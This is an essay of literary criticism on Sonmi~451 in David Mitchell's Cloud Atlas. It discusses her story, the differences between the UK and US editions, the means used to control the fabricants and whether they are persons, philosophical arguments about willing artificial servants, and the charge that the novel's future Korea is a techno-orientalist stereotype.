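# Sonmi~451 in David Mitchell's Cloud Atlas: a servant engineered to obey

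## What is Cloud Atlas, and what happens to Sonmi~451?

*Cloud Atlas* (2004), the third novel by the English writer David Mitchell, consists of six stories. The earliest is set in the mid-nineteenth century and the latest in a far future after civilisation has collapsed. The fifth, "An Orison of Sonmi~451", is an interview with a condemned prisoner in a future Korea. Sonmi~451 is a fabricant, a cloned human whom a corporation grew in a "wombtank" and owns as labour. She used to serve in a fast-food restaurant. Since then she has learned to read and written a tract against the enslavement of her kind, for which the state will execute her a few hours after the interview.

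The first five stories break off partway. The sixth runs without a break, and then the other five resume in reverse order, so the book ends with the story that opened it. Each of the first five appears as an object in the next story.

| Place in the book | Story | Setting and form | Who comes across it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 11th | The Pacific Journal of Adam Ewing | Pacific, mid-1800s; an American lawyer's diary | Robert Frobisher finds half of the torn book |
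| 2nd and 10th | Letters from Zedelghem | Belgium, 1931; letters from Frobisher, a penniless composer | Luisa Rey reads the letters |
| 3rd and 9th | Half-Lives: The First Luisa Rey Mystery | California, 1975; a thriller about a journalist and an unsafe nuclear plant | Timothy Cavendish reads the manuscript |
| 4th and 8th | The Ghastly Ordeal of Timothy Cavendish | England, early 2000s; memoir of a publisher trapped in a nursing home | Sonmi watches the film version |
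| 5th and 7th | An Orison of Sonmi~451 | Future Korea; a recorded interview | Zachry sees the recording |
| 6th | Sloosha's Crossin' an' Ev'rythin' After | Hawaii, after the collapse; Zachry's spoken tale | Nobody |

Mitchell told Three Monkeys Online, in *Silver Daggers and Russian Dolls*, that he drafted each story in full, looked for a cliff-hanger where he could cut it, and then worked out how the next story might contain it. The sixth story appears in no other because, he said, quoting Johnny Rotten, "there's no future". He got the idea of returning to the interrupted stories from Italo Calvino's *If on a Winter's Night a Traveler*, whose interrupted stories never resume. He wondered what would happen if someone put a mirror at the end of such a book. Explaining this to the Washington Post in 2004, he compared his stories to "a row of ever-bigger fish eating the one in front" (reprinted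 in Zeringue, 2006, *What was the inspiration for "Cloud Atlas"?*).

The fish fit the book's theme as well as its form. "It's a book about predacity and predation," Mitchell told the Guardian's interviewer, Denes (2004), in *Apocalypse, maybe*. In a 2007 BBC radio interview, which the science-fiction club Lambda Sci-Fi (2026) quotes, he described this as individuals preying on individuals, tribes on tribes and nations on nations, with each story "reincarnating" the theme in a new setting. He meant "reincarnating" partly literally, because all but one of the main characters are the same soul in different bodies, identified by a birthmark that looks like a comet on Sonmi.

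The novel won the literary fiction prize at the British Book Awards and the Richard & Judy Best Read of the Year, and was shortlisted for the Booker, Nebula and Arthur C. Clarke awards (Burchanoski, 2024, *Stuck in the Middle with You*; Hodder's *Cloud Atlas* page). It was also shortlisted for the James Tait Black prize. Reviewers mostly admired it. Theo Tait, in the Daily Telegraph, was less enthusiastic, complaining that the book wanted to be *The Simpsons* half the time and the Bible the other half.

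### Sonmi's testimony

The interview takes place in a prison in Nea So Copros, a state centred on Korea and run as a corporation, which the novel calls a "corpocracy". A young official, the Archivist, questions Sonmi and records her answers on an orison, a holographic device. Unanimity, the state's security arm, thought a heretic had nothing but sedition to offer the archives, and when Sonmi asks the Archivist whether he is gambling his career on the conversation, he more or less admits it.

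She begins with Papa Song's, a diner in a sealed underground dome. Its servers work nineteen hours a day and never go outside. They expect Xultation, a retirement in Hawaii, after twelve years of work. One of them, Yoona~939, starts to "ascend", the novel's term for a fabricant's growth into full self-awareness, language and curiosity. Yoona talks more, and more fluently, than a server should. Over ten or fifteen secret meetings, she shares a hidden picture book with Sonmi, along with her doubts about what they have learned to believe about the world. On New Year's Eve she seizes a customer's child and makes for the surface in the elevator, which runs only when someone aboard has a "Soul", the implant every citizen carries. Unanimity's men kill her. The news reports accuse her of taking the child as a human shield, and Sonmi tells the Archivist that the media reported what Unanimity told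 them to.

By then Sonmi has begun to ascend too, but she hides it for months. After the manager, Seer Rhee, dies in an office that smells of drugs, a chauffeur named Chang arrives and offers to take her away. He drives her to a university on Mount Taemosan, where she is to be the thesis specimen of a postgraduate named Boom-Sook Kim.

Boom-Sook is too lazy to experiment on anyone. He has bought his thesis from an agent, and fresh data might expose him, so he has Sonmi clean the laboratory and make his tea. Because he neglects her, she is able to educate herself. Wing~027, a fabricant built to work in places too infected or radioactive for ordinary humans, brings her a "sony", here a computer loaded with school lessons, and shows her how to use it. Three weeks after her arrival, Wing burns to death because the student in charge of him has misread a label, which Boom-Sook finds funny. In the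 summer Boom-Sook goes off hunting and forgets to hand Sonmi in for storage, and she spends fifty days alone in the locked laboratory, reading. In the US edition, when the Archivist describes this as solitary confinement, she calls it "fifty glorious days".

That winter Boom-Sook and a drunken friend called Fang take turns shooting fruit off Sonmi's head with a crossbow, until Boom-Sook aims at a plum and hits her ear. Mephi, a professor in the Unanimity faculty and a member of the state's ruling board, walks in. He takes her away from Boom-Sook and enrols her as a student, though researchers go on experimenting on her each morning. She tries two lectures, but her classmates are hostile. A postgraduate named Hae-Joo Im then starts taking her out every ninth night, to a shopping mall and even back to a Papa Song's. On the last of these outings he shows her a forbidden film from long ago, *The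 Ghastly Ordeal of Timothy Cavendish*. Fifty minutes in, they learn that the authorities have arrested Mephi and have ordered their men to interrogate Hae-Joo and kill Sonmi on sight. The first half of her story ends when Hae-Joo tells her, in the same words in both editions, "I am not xactly who I said I am."

When the story resumes, Hae-Joo says that he belongs to Union, a rebel movement. He and Sonmi flee south. In a slum an implanter gives Sonmi a false Soul, and a cosmetic surgeon gives her a new face. They sleep one night in a penthouse above a fabricant nursery and another at a ruined monastery, where an old abbess shelters people who have dropped out of the consumer economy. On the road they meet an executive who has thrown away a living doll, a fabricant made as a toy. Sonmi calls him a murderer. In the UK edition she adds that he was "so shallow he didn't even know it".

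At Pusan they board Papa Song's Golden Ark, the ship that supposedly takes servers to Hawaii after twelve years' service. Sonmi sees them slaughtered on a production line. Their carcasses become Soap, the drugged food that all fabricants live on, and the scraps go into the diners' meals. Union then asks her to write the Declarations, a case for abolition. Unanimity's men arrest her on the afternoon she finishes, in a raid staged for the cameras. She tells the Archivist she expected the raid, because she believes the state scripted the whole rebellion.

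He offers her a last request. She asks for his sony and his access codes so that she can finish "a certain disney I once began" (the US edition's wording). "Disney" means "film" in her English.

### The goddess of the Valley Folk

Centuries later, on the Big Island of Hawaii, a farming people called the Valley Folk pray to a kindly goddess named Sonmi. One of them, Zachry, narrates the sixth story. Meronym, a visitor from the Prescients, the last people with advanced technology, tells him that Sonmi was a martyr and not a god, according to EBSCO's *Cloud Atlas by David Mitchell*. The Valley Folk revere Sonmi but know almost nothing about her life. She was a restaurant server, born in a tank, and a court condemned her for something she wrote. Zachry's son eventually inherits the orison. He can make Sonmi's image appear in the air and speak, but nobody living understands her language.

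Sonmi would have been surprised to be worshipped. When the Archivist asks why Union hid its "messiah" in a colony of dropouts, she answers, "Messiah: what a grandiose title for a Papa Song server." She does expect her Declarations to outlast her, and tells him that she sees "a game beyond the endgame" (both of her remarks are quoted from the US edition). The sixth story suggests that she only partly succeeds. People remember her and worship her, an abolitionist, but this does nothing to stop the Kona, a neighbouring tribe, from carrying off Zachry's brother as a slave.

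### What Mitchell said about his sources

Mitchell has said little about where Sonmi came from. In the Washington Post interview he named a model for each section, and hers was "gossip magazines in which a rather gushing hack interviews some celebrity bigwig". That accounts for the question-and-answer form, and for some of the comedy of a polite interviewer whose subject keeps saying appalling things. Apart from Calvino's, the other books he credited there influenced other parts of the novel. A mention of the Moriori people in Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* led him to the Chatham Islands and Michael King's history *A Land Apart*, and then to the first story. The second story draws on a memoir by the composer Delius's assistant. Looking back on the novel in the Guardian, in *'What'll happen if I try this?'*, Mitchell (2019) listed among its ingredients his anxiety about the new century,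 which was sharper because he had just become a father.

The influences that seem more likely have weaker evidence behind them. The number in Sonmi's name recalls Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*. In *David Mitchell, author of Cloud Atlas and Booker nominee, is a true geek* (Walter, 2015), Mitchell lists Bradbury among his early science-fiction reading but does not connect him with Sonmi. In the US edition, Sonmi reads Orwell and Huxley during her fifty days alone and calls them "Optimists". The joke shows that Mitchell had both writers in mind, but it does not establish that they were his sources.

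Mitchell lived in Japan from his mid-twenties until about 2002. He told Denes that any racism he met there was mild and "never really got above the level of condescension". Denes also writes in her profile that he spent months on a waiting list for a job at McDonald's before leaving Britain, though neither of them connects this to Papa Song's.

### Two editions

The same things happen to Sonmi in the British and American editions of *Cloud Atlas*, but hardly a sentence of her account is the same in both. The literary scholar Martin Paul Eve noticed the discrepancy in an electronic copy of the US text. In *You have to keep track of your changes*, Eve (2016) compared the two versions and asked Mitchell how they had come about. His later book, *Close Reading with Computers*, adds that printed US copies also differ from the UK paperback, so the discrepancy was not caused by a fault in the e-book.

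The British and American texts differ because of a staffing gap. Mitchell's American editor left Random House in spring 2003, and David Ebershoff didn't take the novel on until three or four months later. In the meantime, Mitchell kept revising with his editor and copy-editor in London, and nobody in New York copied the changes across. Ebershoff then sent a substantial list of edits. Mitchell made them in the American text but not in the British one, which was probably entering production by then. When Eve suggested that a story about an archive might have two versions on purpose, Mitchell instead put the differences down to "sloth and authorial innocence".

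Because Sonmi's story is an interview, Eve could number its questions and replies. He counted 210 questions in the UK text and 194 in the US text. The two versions share almost no continuous wording, so he paired exchanges that served roughly the same function in the story. For example, he matched "How did you respond?" in the UK edition with "How did you respond to such blasphemous hubris?" in the US edition. This left 27 UK exchanges with no US counterpart and ten US exchanges with no UK counterpart (one of the ten is only a reply). The order also changes in four places.

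The totals are simple counts, but the 27 and the ten depend on judgement, as Eve says. For example, the eighth UK question is whether fabricants dream, and the sixth US question is about their sense of time. These could be paired, since both test how human a fabricant's mind is, but Eve left the dreaming question unpaired because a later UK question also deals with time. He also places the American mid-story break inconsistently, after question 108 in his article and after question 120 in his table. The table is probably right, because 120 out of 194 matches the split of five-eighths to three-eighths that the critic Patrick O'Donnell reported from the US text.

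Some of the passages that appear in only one edition change how a reader feels about the characters. In the UK edition, Yoona calls Seer Rhee a roach to his face, and he beats her savagely and rips the service stars from her collar. The US edition leaves this out and puts more weight on mental illness brought on by a botched experiment. Eve thinks this difference will make British readers sympathise with Yoona more, which seems right. The Archivist calls the slaughter ship "industrialized evil" only in the US edition, a phrase that reminds Eve of the Holocaust. He asks Sonmi whether she loved Hae-Joo only in the UK edition.

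The UK and US editions start to differ at Sonmi~451's first words. In both, the Archivist opens by assuring her that her version of the truth is what matters. She replies, "No other version of the truth has ever mattered to me" in the UK edition, and "Truth is singular. Its 'versions' are mistruths" in the US edition. Eve reads the UK line as social constructivist, meaning that people make truth rather than find it, and the US line as a rejection of that view.

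He is surely right about the American line, but he may read too much into the British one. A prisoner can say that no account but her own has ever mattered to her and still think hers is correct. In the British text she accepts the Archivist's word "version" and claims one as her own. In the US text she refuses the word, and with it the favour the Archivist thinks he is doing her. That refusal matters more by the end of the interview, after she has said that the state invented the conspiracy for which it tried her. An American reader can then look back and see that she called the official story a lie in her first reply, while a British reader sees that she did not care what the official story was.

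Critics who quote Sonmi without checking both editions can rely on lines that appear in only one. For example, Nicholas Dunlop based an argument about the blindness of the ruling class on her remark, found only in the UK edition, that the eyes of purebloods (people born naturally) cannot see the differences between fabricants.

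## How are the fabricants kept obedient, and are they persons?

Papa Song's manages its servers' bodies, memories and beliefs, and keeps the door locked. Stimulin, a stimulant in the air supply, wakes them at half past four. They wash, put on fresh uniforms and gather for Matins, a morning service. From five o'clock they wait on customers for nineteen hours, and the corporation regards any rest as "time theft" (US edition). Then they clean the restaurant, hold an evening service, take their Soap and sleep. In the UK edition, Sonmi says the restaurant has about fourteen servers and seats four hundred. Eve calculates in *The Two Editions of Cloud Atlas* that this is nearly thirty customers per server.

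### The controls at Papa Song's

Control of fabricants starts with their genes. Genomicists, who design them, build servers to withstand a nineteen-hour day and, according to the Archivist in the UK edition, give them weak memories. Training, which the novel calls Orientation, then teaches servers only the words they need for the job.

Soap keeps the servers in that condition. Each nightly sac contains a sedative and "amnesiads", drugs that dull curiosity and erase any extra words a server has picked up. The usual dose of the sedative is three milligrams. Seer Rhee, the manager, who drugs himself with Soap every tenth night, dies after taking what looks like a quarter of a litre. Even so, the servers who saw Yoona die wake the next morning remembering most of it. Soap is also cheap, since it is made from dead fabricants. In a passage from the US edition quoted in LitCharts' *Hae-Joo Im Quotes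 in Cloud Atlas*, Sonmi describes "a perfect food cycle" in which the same liquefied flesh also supplies the wombtanks where new fabricants grow.

The servers worship Papa Song, a clownish hologram who preaches to them each morning from a plinth. At Matins they recite six Catechisms. The third forbids a server to keep anything for herself, because that would deny Papa Song's love and cheat him of his "Investment", the debt she owes for having been made. The sixth, in the UK edition, is a timetable: "One Year, One Star, Twelve Stars to Xultation!" After Yoona's death, Papa Song adds a rule about vigilance against evil and ranks it above the others. The religion also makes the servers police one another. Sonmi knows she could lose a star for failing to inform on Yoona, and the other servers sense Yoona's offences and avoid her.

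The stars are badges that Seer Rhee fixes to each collar on New Year's Day. Servers with twelve leave by the elevator while the rest watch with envy. Later, those still at work see film of their former colleagues in Hawaii, who have become consumers with Souls of their own and urge them to repay the Investment diligently. Technicians in Neo Edo make this film on computers. Yoona notices problems with the story before Sonmi does. She asks why fabricants are born in debt and purebloods are not, who decided that repayment takes twelve years and why not fewer, and how Papa Song can stand on his plinth in the restaurant while he strolls along a beach in Hawaii.

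A server who saw through all of this would still be twelve floors underground, in a sealed dome about eighty metres across in the UK edition, with no real windows and no calendar. The elevator will not move without a Soul aboard, and the Archivist reckons that Unanimity would round up two fabricants without Souls on the surface in five minutes. Ignorance also confines the servers. Yoona's idea of the outside world comes from a book of illustrated fairy tales, which she takes for a broken sony that shows real places. She dies trying to reach forests and mountains that do not exist.

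Open violence plays a smaller part. In the UK edition the manager may legally damage "property", meaning the servers, but he loses standing if he does. In the US edition Rhee sends for a company doctor to examine Yoona, but she behaves normally and the doctor declares her healthy. Rhee can then no longer punish her without implying that a senior colleague was wrong.

### Ascension

Yoona's speech changes first. She talks more, in longer and stranger sentences, and she jokes, singing silly versions of the company hymn and imitating purebloods' yawns and burps. "Humor is the ovum of dissent, and the Juche should fear it," Sonmi says in the US edition. In the UK edition, Yoona's first public offence is to speak to a customer who has not addressed her. Sonmi's own ascension begins with a voice in her head, which frightens her until she learns that nobody else can hear it. Her vocabulary then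 starts to reveal the change. When she tries to say "good", she says "favorable" or "pleasing" without meaning to (US edition). She becomes intensely curious and feels cut off from the other servers, whose untroubled minds she envies.

Someone has lowered the amnesiads in Yoona's Soap and added chemicals that trigger ascension. When Yoona's brain chemistry becomes unstable, Sonmi gets the same treatment. The experiment supposedly belongs to Boom-Sook Kim, the idle student who later takes charge of Sonmi, but he bought his thesis, which was stolen from Yusouf Suleiman, a researcher at an obscure institute in Baikal whom extremists had killed years before. The agent who sold the thesis arranged for people inside Papa Song's to put Suleiman's formula into the Soap. Boom-Sook's tutor asks no questions because, as Sonmi puts it in the US edition, "Professors who value tenure do not muckrake the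 sons of future Juche Boardmen." Boom-Sook has thus unknowingly achieved the first stable ascension, which the Archivist calls the "holy grail of psychogenomics" in both editions.

Sonmi believes that ascension "merely frees what Soap represses" (US edition), including a personality that every fabricant has from the start. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because it both lowered the dose of amnesiads and added another drug. Nobody can tell whether lowering the amnesiads alone would make a server ascend.

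The same uncertainty affects a reading that links Sonmi with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. *Recycled Creatures and Rogue Genomes* (Economides, 2009) argues that Sonmi updates and radicalises Shelley's warning to science, and that her "irreducibly unpredictable" identity suggests nature resists control even in a society that seeks absolute power over living things. Some details fit this reading well. Sonmi has a birthmark, although the engineers have removed birthmarks from fabricants, and like Frankenstein's creature she educates herself while her supposed maker neglects her. But her awakening is poor evidence of nature's resistance, because people caused it with a formula. If she is right that the state was directing events while she was still a server, the authorities wanted her ascension, though they may not have predicted how she would use it.

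Union plans to make millions of fabricants ascend at once by slipping Suleiman's catalyst into the supply at the Soap plants and wombtanks. The Archivist calls this lunacy and asks what even ten million of them (six million in the UK edition) could do against a state with an army of two million. Sonmi asks him who would then work the factory lines. When he answers that Unanimity would keep order, she reminds him that Yoona preferred death to slavery. The strategy is reasonable because the economy depends on fabricant labour. Neither she nor the Archivist asks whether the fabricants would agree. Union would alter the fabricants' minds without their consent, through the same food that the corporations use to sedate them, and Sonmi has told the Archivist that ascension can drive a fabricant mad.

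### Sonmi's case for personhood

The Archivist is a decent man who begins with the prejudices of his class. In the US edition, he mentions the popular belief that fabricants have no personalities. Sonmi replies that "This fallacy is propagated for the comfort of purebloods." She says that enslaving an individual would trouble their consciences, but owning a clone troubles them no more than owning the latest car. Because purebloods cannot see the differences between fabricants, she says, they assume there are none. She insists that even fabricants of one type from one wombtank are "as singular as snowflakes". A little later, while asking about Yoona's "deviances", the Archivist stops himself and suggests that "singularities" might be a better word.

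Sonmi's argument explains why purebloods would want to believe that fabricants lack personalities, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Her passing remarks about the servers who had not ascended are better evidence. They envied the colleagues who left for Hawaii, and Yoona's impressions amused even the Ma-Leu-Das, whom Sonmi thought stiff. In the UK edition the servers dream, and Sonmi calls her dreams "all I have ever truly owned".

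Real biology also supports her. Clayton (2023), in *Clones and Other Sorrows*, a chapter mainly about Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, explains that a human clone would be a unique individual, not a carbon copy. He borrows the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that identical twins are more alike than a clone and its original, because twins also share a womb and a period of history, yet nobody doubts that twins are two people. Fabricants from one wombtank are in much the same position.

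The expert witnesses at Sonmi's trial were harder to persuade than the Archivist, and many denied that a fabricant could have written the Declarations. "How lazily 'xperts' dismiss what they fail to understand!" she says, in the same words in both editions. Their reasoning is circular if they rejected her authorship only because they believed no fabricant could write such a thing. Their denial is also hard to reconcile with the trial, because condemning her for the Declarations makes sense only if she wrote them and could be held responsible for them.

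Sonmi's sisters cannot write a manifesto or, the Archivist says, put together an original sentence of five words, but this is partly because their owner lowers their capacities every night through their food. A defender of the system might accept that Sonmi is a person and deny that her sisters are, but that would make personhood depend on a fabricant's diet. We do not usually think that a human being under heavy sedation is no longer a person.

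In *Subaltern Framings of the Posthuman in Jeanette Winterson's THE STONE GODS*, Diamant (2016) asks why purebloods look down on beings who may be cleverer than they are. She compares Sonmi with Spike, Winterson's intelligent robot, and describes both as subalterns, people whom the powerful keep beneath notice. She argues that such beings blur the line around humanity, so humans make scapegoats of them to preserve the illusion that human identity is stable.

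This fits the way people treat fabricants in the story. Boom-Sook talks to Sonmi as purebloods talk to a cat. In the US edition, after Yoona's death, journalists photograph her replacement lying in the elevator with a "~939" sticker on her collar and tomato sauce all over her. It explains Sonmi's trial less convincingly, because the state's motives there are practical. According to *The Two Editions of Cloud Atlas*, the trial presents her as dangerous so that the government can bring in harsh new laws. The rulers only need to exploit the public's anxiety about what a human being is, and may not share it.

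### The staged rebellion

Sonmi tells the Archivist that once she had finished her manifesto, the next stage could only be her arrest. In both editions she calls the whole affair a "theatrical production" that began while she was still serving at Papa Song's. The Archivist struggles to take this in and asks about one person after another, and she answers that not everyone was acting. Xi-Li, a young man who died during her escape from the university, was a sincere idealist. Union is real, but its purpose is to gather malcontents where Unanimity can watch them and to give the state an enemy.

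She has no documents to prove any of this, and nobody else in the novel confirms it. She infers it from events that were too convenient. Wing~027, the fabricant who taught her to use a computer, was as stable an ascendant as she was, so she cannot have been as precious to Union as its members claimed. In an earlier exchange in the UK edition, Unanimity seems to know only part of Union's plan, and *The Two Editions of Cloud Atlas* notes that this appears to contradict her later claim. She may be telling the story in the order she understood it. Still, her theory explains a good deal, including why a chauffeur was waiting in the restaurant the morning after Seer Rhee died.

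If she is right, everyone who has taken an interest in Sonmi has used her. Papa Song's wanted her labour, Boom-Sook wanted a degree, and Union offered her a cause so that Unanimity could have a villain. Her reason for cooperating is the best evidence that she is more than an instrument. When the Archivist asks why she went along with a plot she had seen through, she asks why any martyr cooperates with his judases. The state used her show trial to frighten people about fabricants, but the broadcasts gave her publicity that no rebel could have bought, and she used them to publish the case for freeing fabricants. In the US text that LitCharts quotes, she boasts that every schoolchild now knows her twelve "blasphemies".

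The UK edition raises more sharply the question of how free she was when she did this. In both editions, Chang tells her to come with him or face exposure as a Union spy, and the Archivist says this was not much of a choice. In the UK edition, she replies, "It was the first choice of my life". Yet near the end of that edition, when he asks about regrets, she says she cannot have any because free will plays no part in her story. *The Two Editions of Cloud Atlas* treats this denial as dehumanising and contrasts it with the Archivist's next question, whether she loved Hae-Joo Im, which makes her seem more human again.

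Sonmi's denial of free will need not make her any less of a person. Many philosophers have denied free will without being thought less human. She is also speaking about her story, in which other people decided when she would leave the restaurant, whom she would meet and what she would see aboard the slaughter ship. They presumably wanted a manifesto from her as well, but she wrote it herself and decided what she hopes to gain from its publication. American readers never see the denial, so they have less reason to doubt that she cooperated freely.

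### Are the fabricants willing servants?

In the US edition Sonmi concedes that fabricants are the happiest class in the state, as the genomicists insist, if happiness means only the absence of adversity. But she says they are the most miserable if it means having a purpose or exercising one's will. Philosophers have similarly argued over artificial servants. Steve Petersen defends making them, according to the summary in Schwitzgebel (2025), *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*. He argues that if a human being can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, engineers may reasonably design an intelligent machine that would think it over and gladly choose the same. Bales (2024) disagrees in *Against Willing Servitude*. He defines a willing servant as one that wants to serve and has no contrary desires. The servants he considers also enjoy the work,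 could leave at any time, and have had these desires since they came into existence. Neither Bales nor Schwitzgebel mentions *Cloud Atlas*. Bales takes his fictional example from *Brave New World*, and Schwitzgebel takes his from Ishiguro and Douglas Adams.

Papa Song's servers do not meet Bales's definition of willing servants. They cannot leave, and the company has to drug them every night to stop other desires from forming. Most importantly, they look forward to the end of their service. They work to pay off a debt and earn a retirement, and Bales explicitly distinguishes willing servants from people who serve for a wage or to avoid punishment. The fabricants are closer to indentured labourers whose employer is lying about the contract. Petersen could therefore condemn Papa Song's and keep his whole defence of willing servants, so the novel is not a counterexample to it.

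The novel never shows a servant who obeys without being drugged or lied to, but Bales and Schwitzgebel object to creating one. Bales thinks she would still lack autonomy, because all her desires would derive from someone else's, and that by designing her that way her makers would have failed to respect her as an agent. He also rejects the defence that she cannot complain because she would not otherwise exist. He argues that a couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery would do wrong, even if the child's life was better than no life at all. The same argument refutes the reasoning behind the Investment, which charges fabricants for their own creation.

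Schwitzgebel wants any artificial being with humanlike moral standing to be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression, however happy it might be without that ability. Yoona and Sonmi meet this standard, while the clones in *Never Let Me Go* come closer to failing it. Clayton observes that the clones move about freely as adults, without surveillance, and never think of rebelling because they have completely accepted the role society gave them. Papa Song's needs the Soap and the locked elevator because it has never managed to produce servants who accept their role so completely.

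## Is the novel's future Korea an orientalist stereotype?

Papa Song's servers look alike, work punishing hours and, as long as the Soap works, don't complain. Western writers described Asian workers in similar terms long before Cloud Atlas, and some critics think Nea So Copros continues the tradition. They call it techno-orientalism, the portrayal of Asia and Asians as technologically advanced but less than fully human.

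### From orientalism to techno-orientalism

In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said argued that Europeans had come to picture the East as backward and unchanging, which let them think of themselves as modern by contrast. Orientalism, he wrote, "has less to do with the Orient than it does with 'our' world".

By the 1980s that picture no longer fitted Japan, whose cars and electronics were selling all over the West. David Morley and Kevin Robins coined "techno-orientalism" in *Spaces of Identity* (1995) for the picture that replaced it. They reasoned that if the future is technological and technology has become Japanese, then "the future is now Japanese, too". They were describing a Western anxiety, which came with a stereotype of Japanese culture as "cold, impersonal and machine-like", authoritarian and emotionally cut off from everyone else. In *A Poor Man from a Poor Country*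 (2015), Charles Park quotes this description to explain why critics took the Korean-born artist Nam June Paik's use of television as an expression of his Asianness.

Roh, Huang and Niu, in *Technologizing Orientalism* (2015), define techno-orientalism more broadly, as imagining Asia and Asians "in hypo- or hypertechnological terms". A character can fit the stereotype by having too little technology or too much. Sax Rohmer's villain Dr Fu Manchu (1912) fits it in both ways, since he commands all the resources of science but has to kidnap European engineers to strengthen China. Techno-orientalism often places Asia in the future rather than in the past, where Said's orientalism keeps it. Asians as well as Westerners now produce techno-orientalism, but in *Desiring Machines, Repellant Subjects*, the conclusion to the same collection, the three editors argue that the West still benefits. Asia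 becomes modern in these stories only by becoming inhuman, which leaves the West with a "monopoly over liberal humanism".

The history of labour bears most directly on Sonmi. Roh and colleagues quote John Miller, a California senator who in 1881 called Chinese workers "automatic engines of flesh and blood". In 1902 the American Federation of Labor campaigned to keep Chinese immigrants out of the country, arguing that their bodies could withstand deprivations that American and European bodies could not. In the novel, the genomicists of Nea So Copros have built workers who fit that description.

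### The charge against the novel

Much of the criticism that links techno-orientalism to *Cloud Atlas* is about the 2012 film. Shin's *Engineering the Techno-Orient* (2017) discusses the film, and a thesis by Atmadja (2023) analyses it alongside *Ex Machina* and *Ghost in the Shell*. Jane Chi Hyun Park's chapter on the "technologized Korean woman" in *Techno-Orientalism 2.0* (2025), edited by Roh and three colleagues, is probably about the film too, since it pairs *Cloud Atlas* with the South Korean film *Shiri*. Objections to the film's look or casting don't automatically apply to the novel.

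Roh and colleagues place the novel itself among works that use in earnest a convention the cartoon series *Futurama* mocks, in which a high-tech East Asia signals the future. They think the convention helped Mitchell, who had six settings to establish, show readers quickly that they had reached the future. They acknowledge that he is criticising a society in which fabricants must serve and purebloods must consume, but they object that his setting confirms the idea that oppressive futures belong in Asia. They add that Sonmi writes her declaration of rights only after reading the classics of Western civilisation, which suggests that only a "Western-coded subject" can become free in such a place.

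The board that rules Nea So Copros is called Juche, after North Korea's state ideology, although it governs a consumer economy much more like the South's. The name is partly a joke that a corporate boardroom can be as totalitarian as a communist party, but the joke works only on readers who already find the Korean word sinister. The ruined monastery where Sonmi shelters also fits the habit Roh and colleagues describe of portraying Asia as premodern and hypermodern at once.

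The servers fit the stereotype best. They are young women whom a company grows in batches and sorts into types, so a dinery has several Yoonas. *Desiring Machines, Repellant Subjects* describes how Western commentators attributed the economic rise of South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore to the character of their workers, who would supposedly give up a nine-to-five day for "an Eastern five-to-nine". Sonmi's shift also starts at five in the morning, and it ends at midnight.

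The claim about the Western classics is only half right, because Sonmi does not owe her self-awareness to them. In the US edition, as excerpted by Eve, she tells the Archivist that her ascension "had already begun" around the time of Yoona's death, when Sonmi was still at Papa Song's. Her anger did not come from the classics either. When the Archivist asks what she felt after Wing~027 burned, she answers "Fury", and she felt it before her fifty days alone with her books.

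Her political education, however, draws on English and American sources. In the US edition she reads Orwell and Huxley, and the film she asks to finish before she dies is about an English publisher. The title of her tract, the Declarations, recalls the American Declaration of Independence. Mitchell could have given her a Korean rebel or philosopher to read, and her reading of English authors is the best evidence Roh and colleagues have.

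The question of orientalism also concerns Mitchell himself, a white Englishman writing in the first person as an enslaved Korean clone. In *Class #4*, a set of lecture slides for a literature course at the University of California, Irvine, Jeon asks students how an author's mastery is related to a coloniser's. Mitchell's years in Japan don't do much to answer this concern, since Japan is not Korea and once ruled it as a colony. Still, an author's nationality cannot show that his portrait is false. Sonmi is the most intelligent person in her story. She corrects her interviewer and jokes at his expense, and it would be hard to call her cold or machine-like.

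### Western brands and colonial slavery

Mitchell's target seems to be American consumer capitalism, which in his future has spread to Korea. Many things around Sonmi have Western names. In the US edition a car is a ford, a clock is a rolex and a film is a disney, although her computer, a sony, has a Japanese name. Eve calls Papa Song's a parody of McDonald's and thinks the parody is stronger in one edition than in the other. In the UK edition only, Sonmi says that her days there were "as uniform as the fries we vended", which is also a pun on the servers' clothes. The clownish mascot also recalls McDonald's, and the name of the ship on which servers die, the Golden Ark, sounds very like the Golden Arches.

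This defence is weaker than it looks, because techno-orientalism can include an Asia made of Western parts. Roh and colleagues discuss an essay in which the novelist William Gibson says that Japan became futuristic by swallowing the Industrial Revolution whole. They observe that in his version Japan is "more West than the West". A Korea full of American brands could be a stereotype of the same kind, in which a Western author exaggerates habits he dislikes at home and places them somewhere foreign.

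The other stories make a better defence. In the first, the American diarist Adam Ewing meets Autua, a Moriori man enslaved by Maori invaders, and comes to support the abolition of slavery. Knepper (2016), in *Toward a Theory of Experimental World Epic*, argues that the novel subverts colonial discourse by setting histories of abolition side by side, with Autua and Ewing at one end and Sonmi at the other. The stories in between include a Californian power company that will kill to hide the faults in its reactor and an English nursing home that imprisons its residents. Because the novel shows people preying on one another across periods and continents, it gives no reason to think Koreans are especially prone to it.

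Cannibalism connects the stories in a similar way. European colonisers used the word "cannibal" to mark other peoples as savages. In *Cannibalism as a Metaphor of Consumerism in David Mitchell's Cloud Atlas*, Krisztán (2019) compares the book's cannibal tribes with the industry that recycles its clones into fast food, and argues that the comparison makes it harder to separate the civilised from the savage. Customers at Papa Song's unknowingly eat human flesh in a clean, well-lit restaurant, so the insult once aimed at Pacific islanders fits these customers better, and by extension consumers generally.

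Knepper goes further and calls the book itself a "global cannibal" that consumes other people's cultures and sells the result, though she thinks it is self-aware and critical about this. She also finds its treatment of indigenous Hawaiians somewhat problematic. In *Some thoughts…* (2015), Eve credits the novel with drawing attention to the genocide of the Moriori, which the West has largely overlooked, and observes that literature departments like this kind of thing. He then considers whether it might be a conservative book all the same. Its attention to the Moriori doesn't rule out a careless portrayal of Korea.

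Jeon connects the Korean story to colonialism through its position in the book. In the slides, Jeon describes the central problem of both orientalism and techno-orientalism as "how to control people who do not wish to be controlled", which is also a fair description of the problem that Papa Song's solves with Soap and a locked elevator. Jeon then points out that Mitchell puts a colonial first contact at the centre of *Cloud Atlas*, in the sixth story, when Meronym comes to live among Zachry's people. The two halves of Sonmi's testimony come immediately before and after that story.

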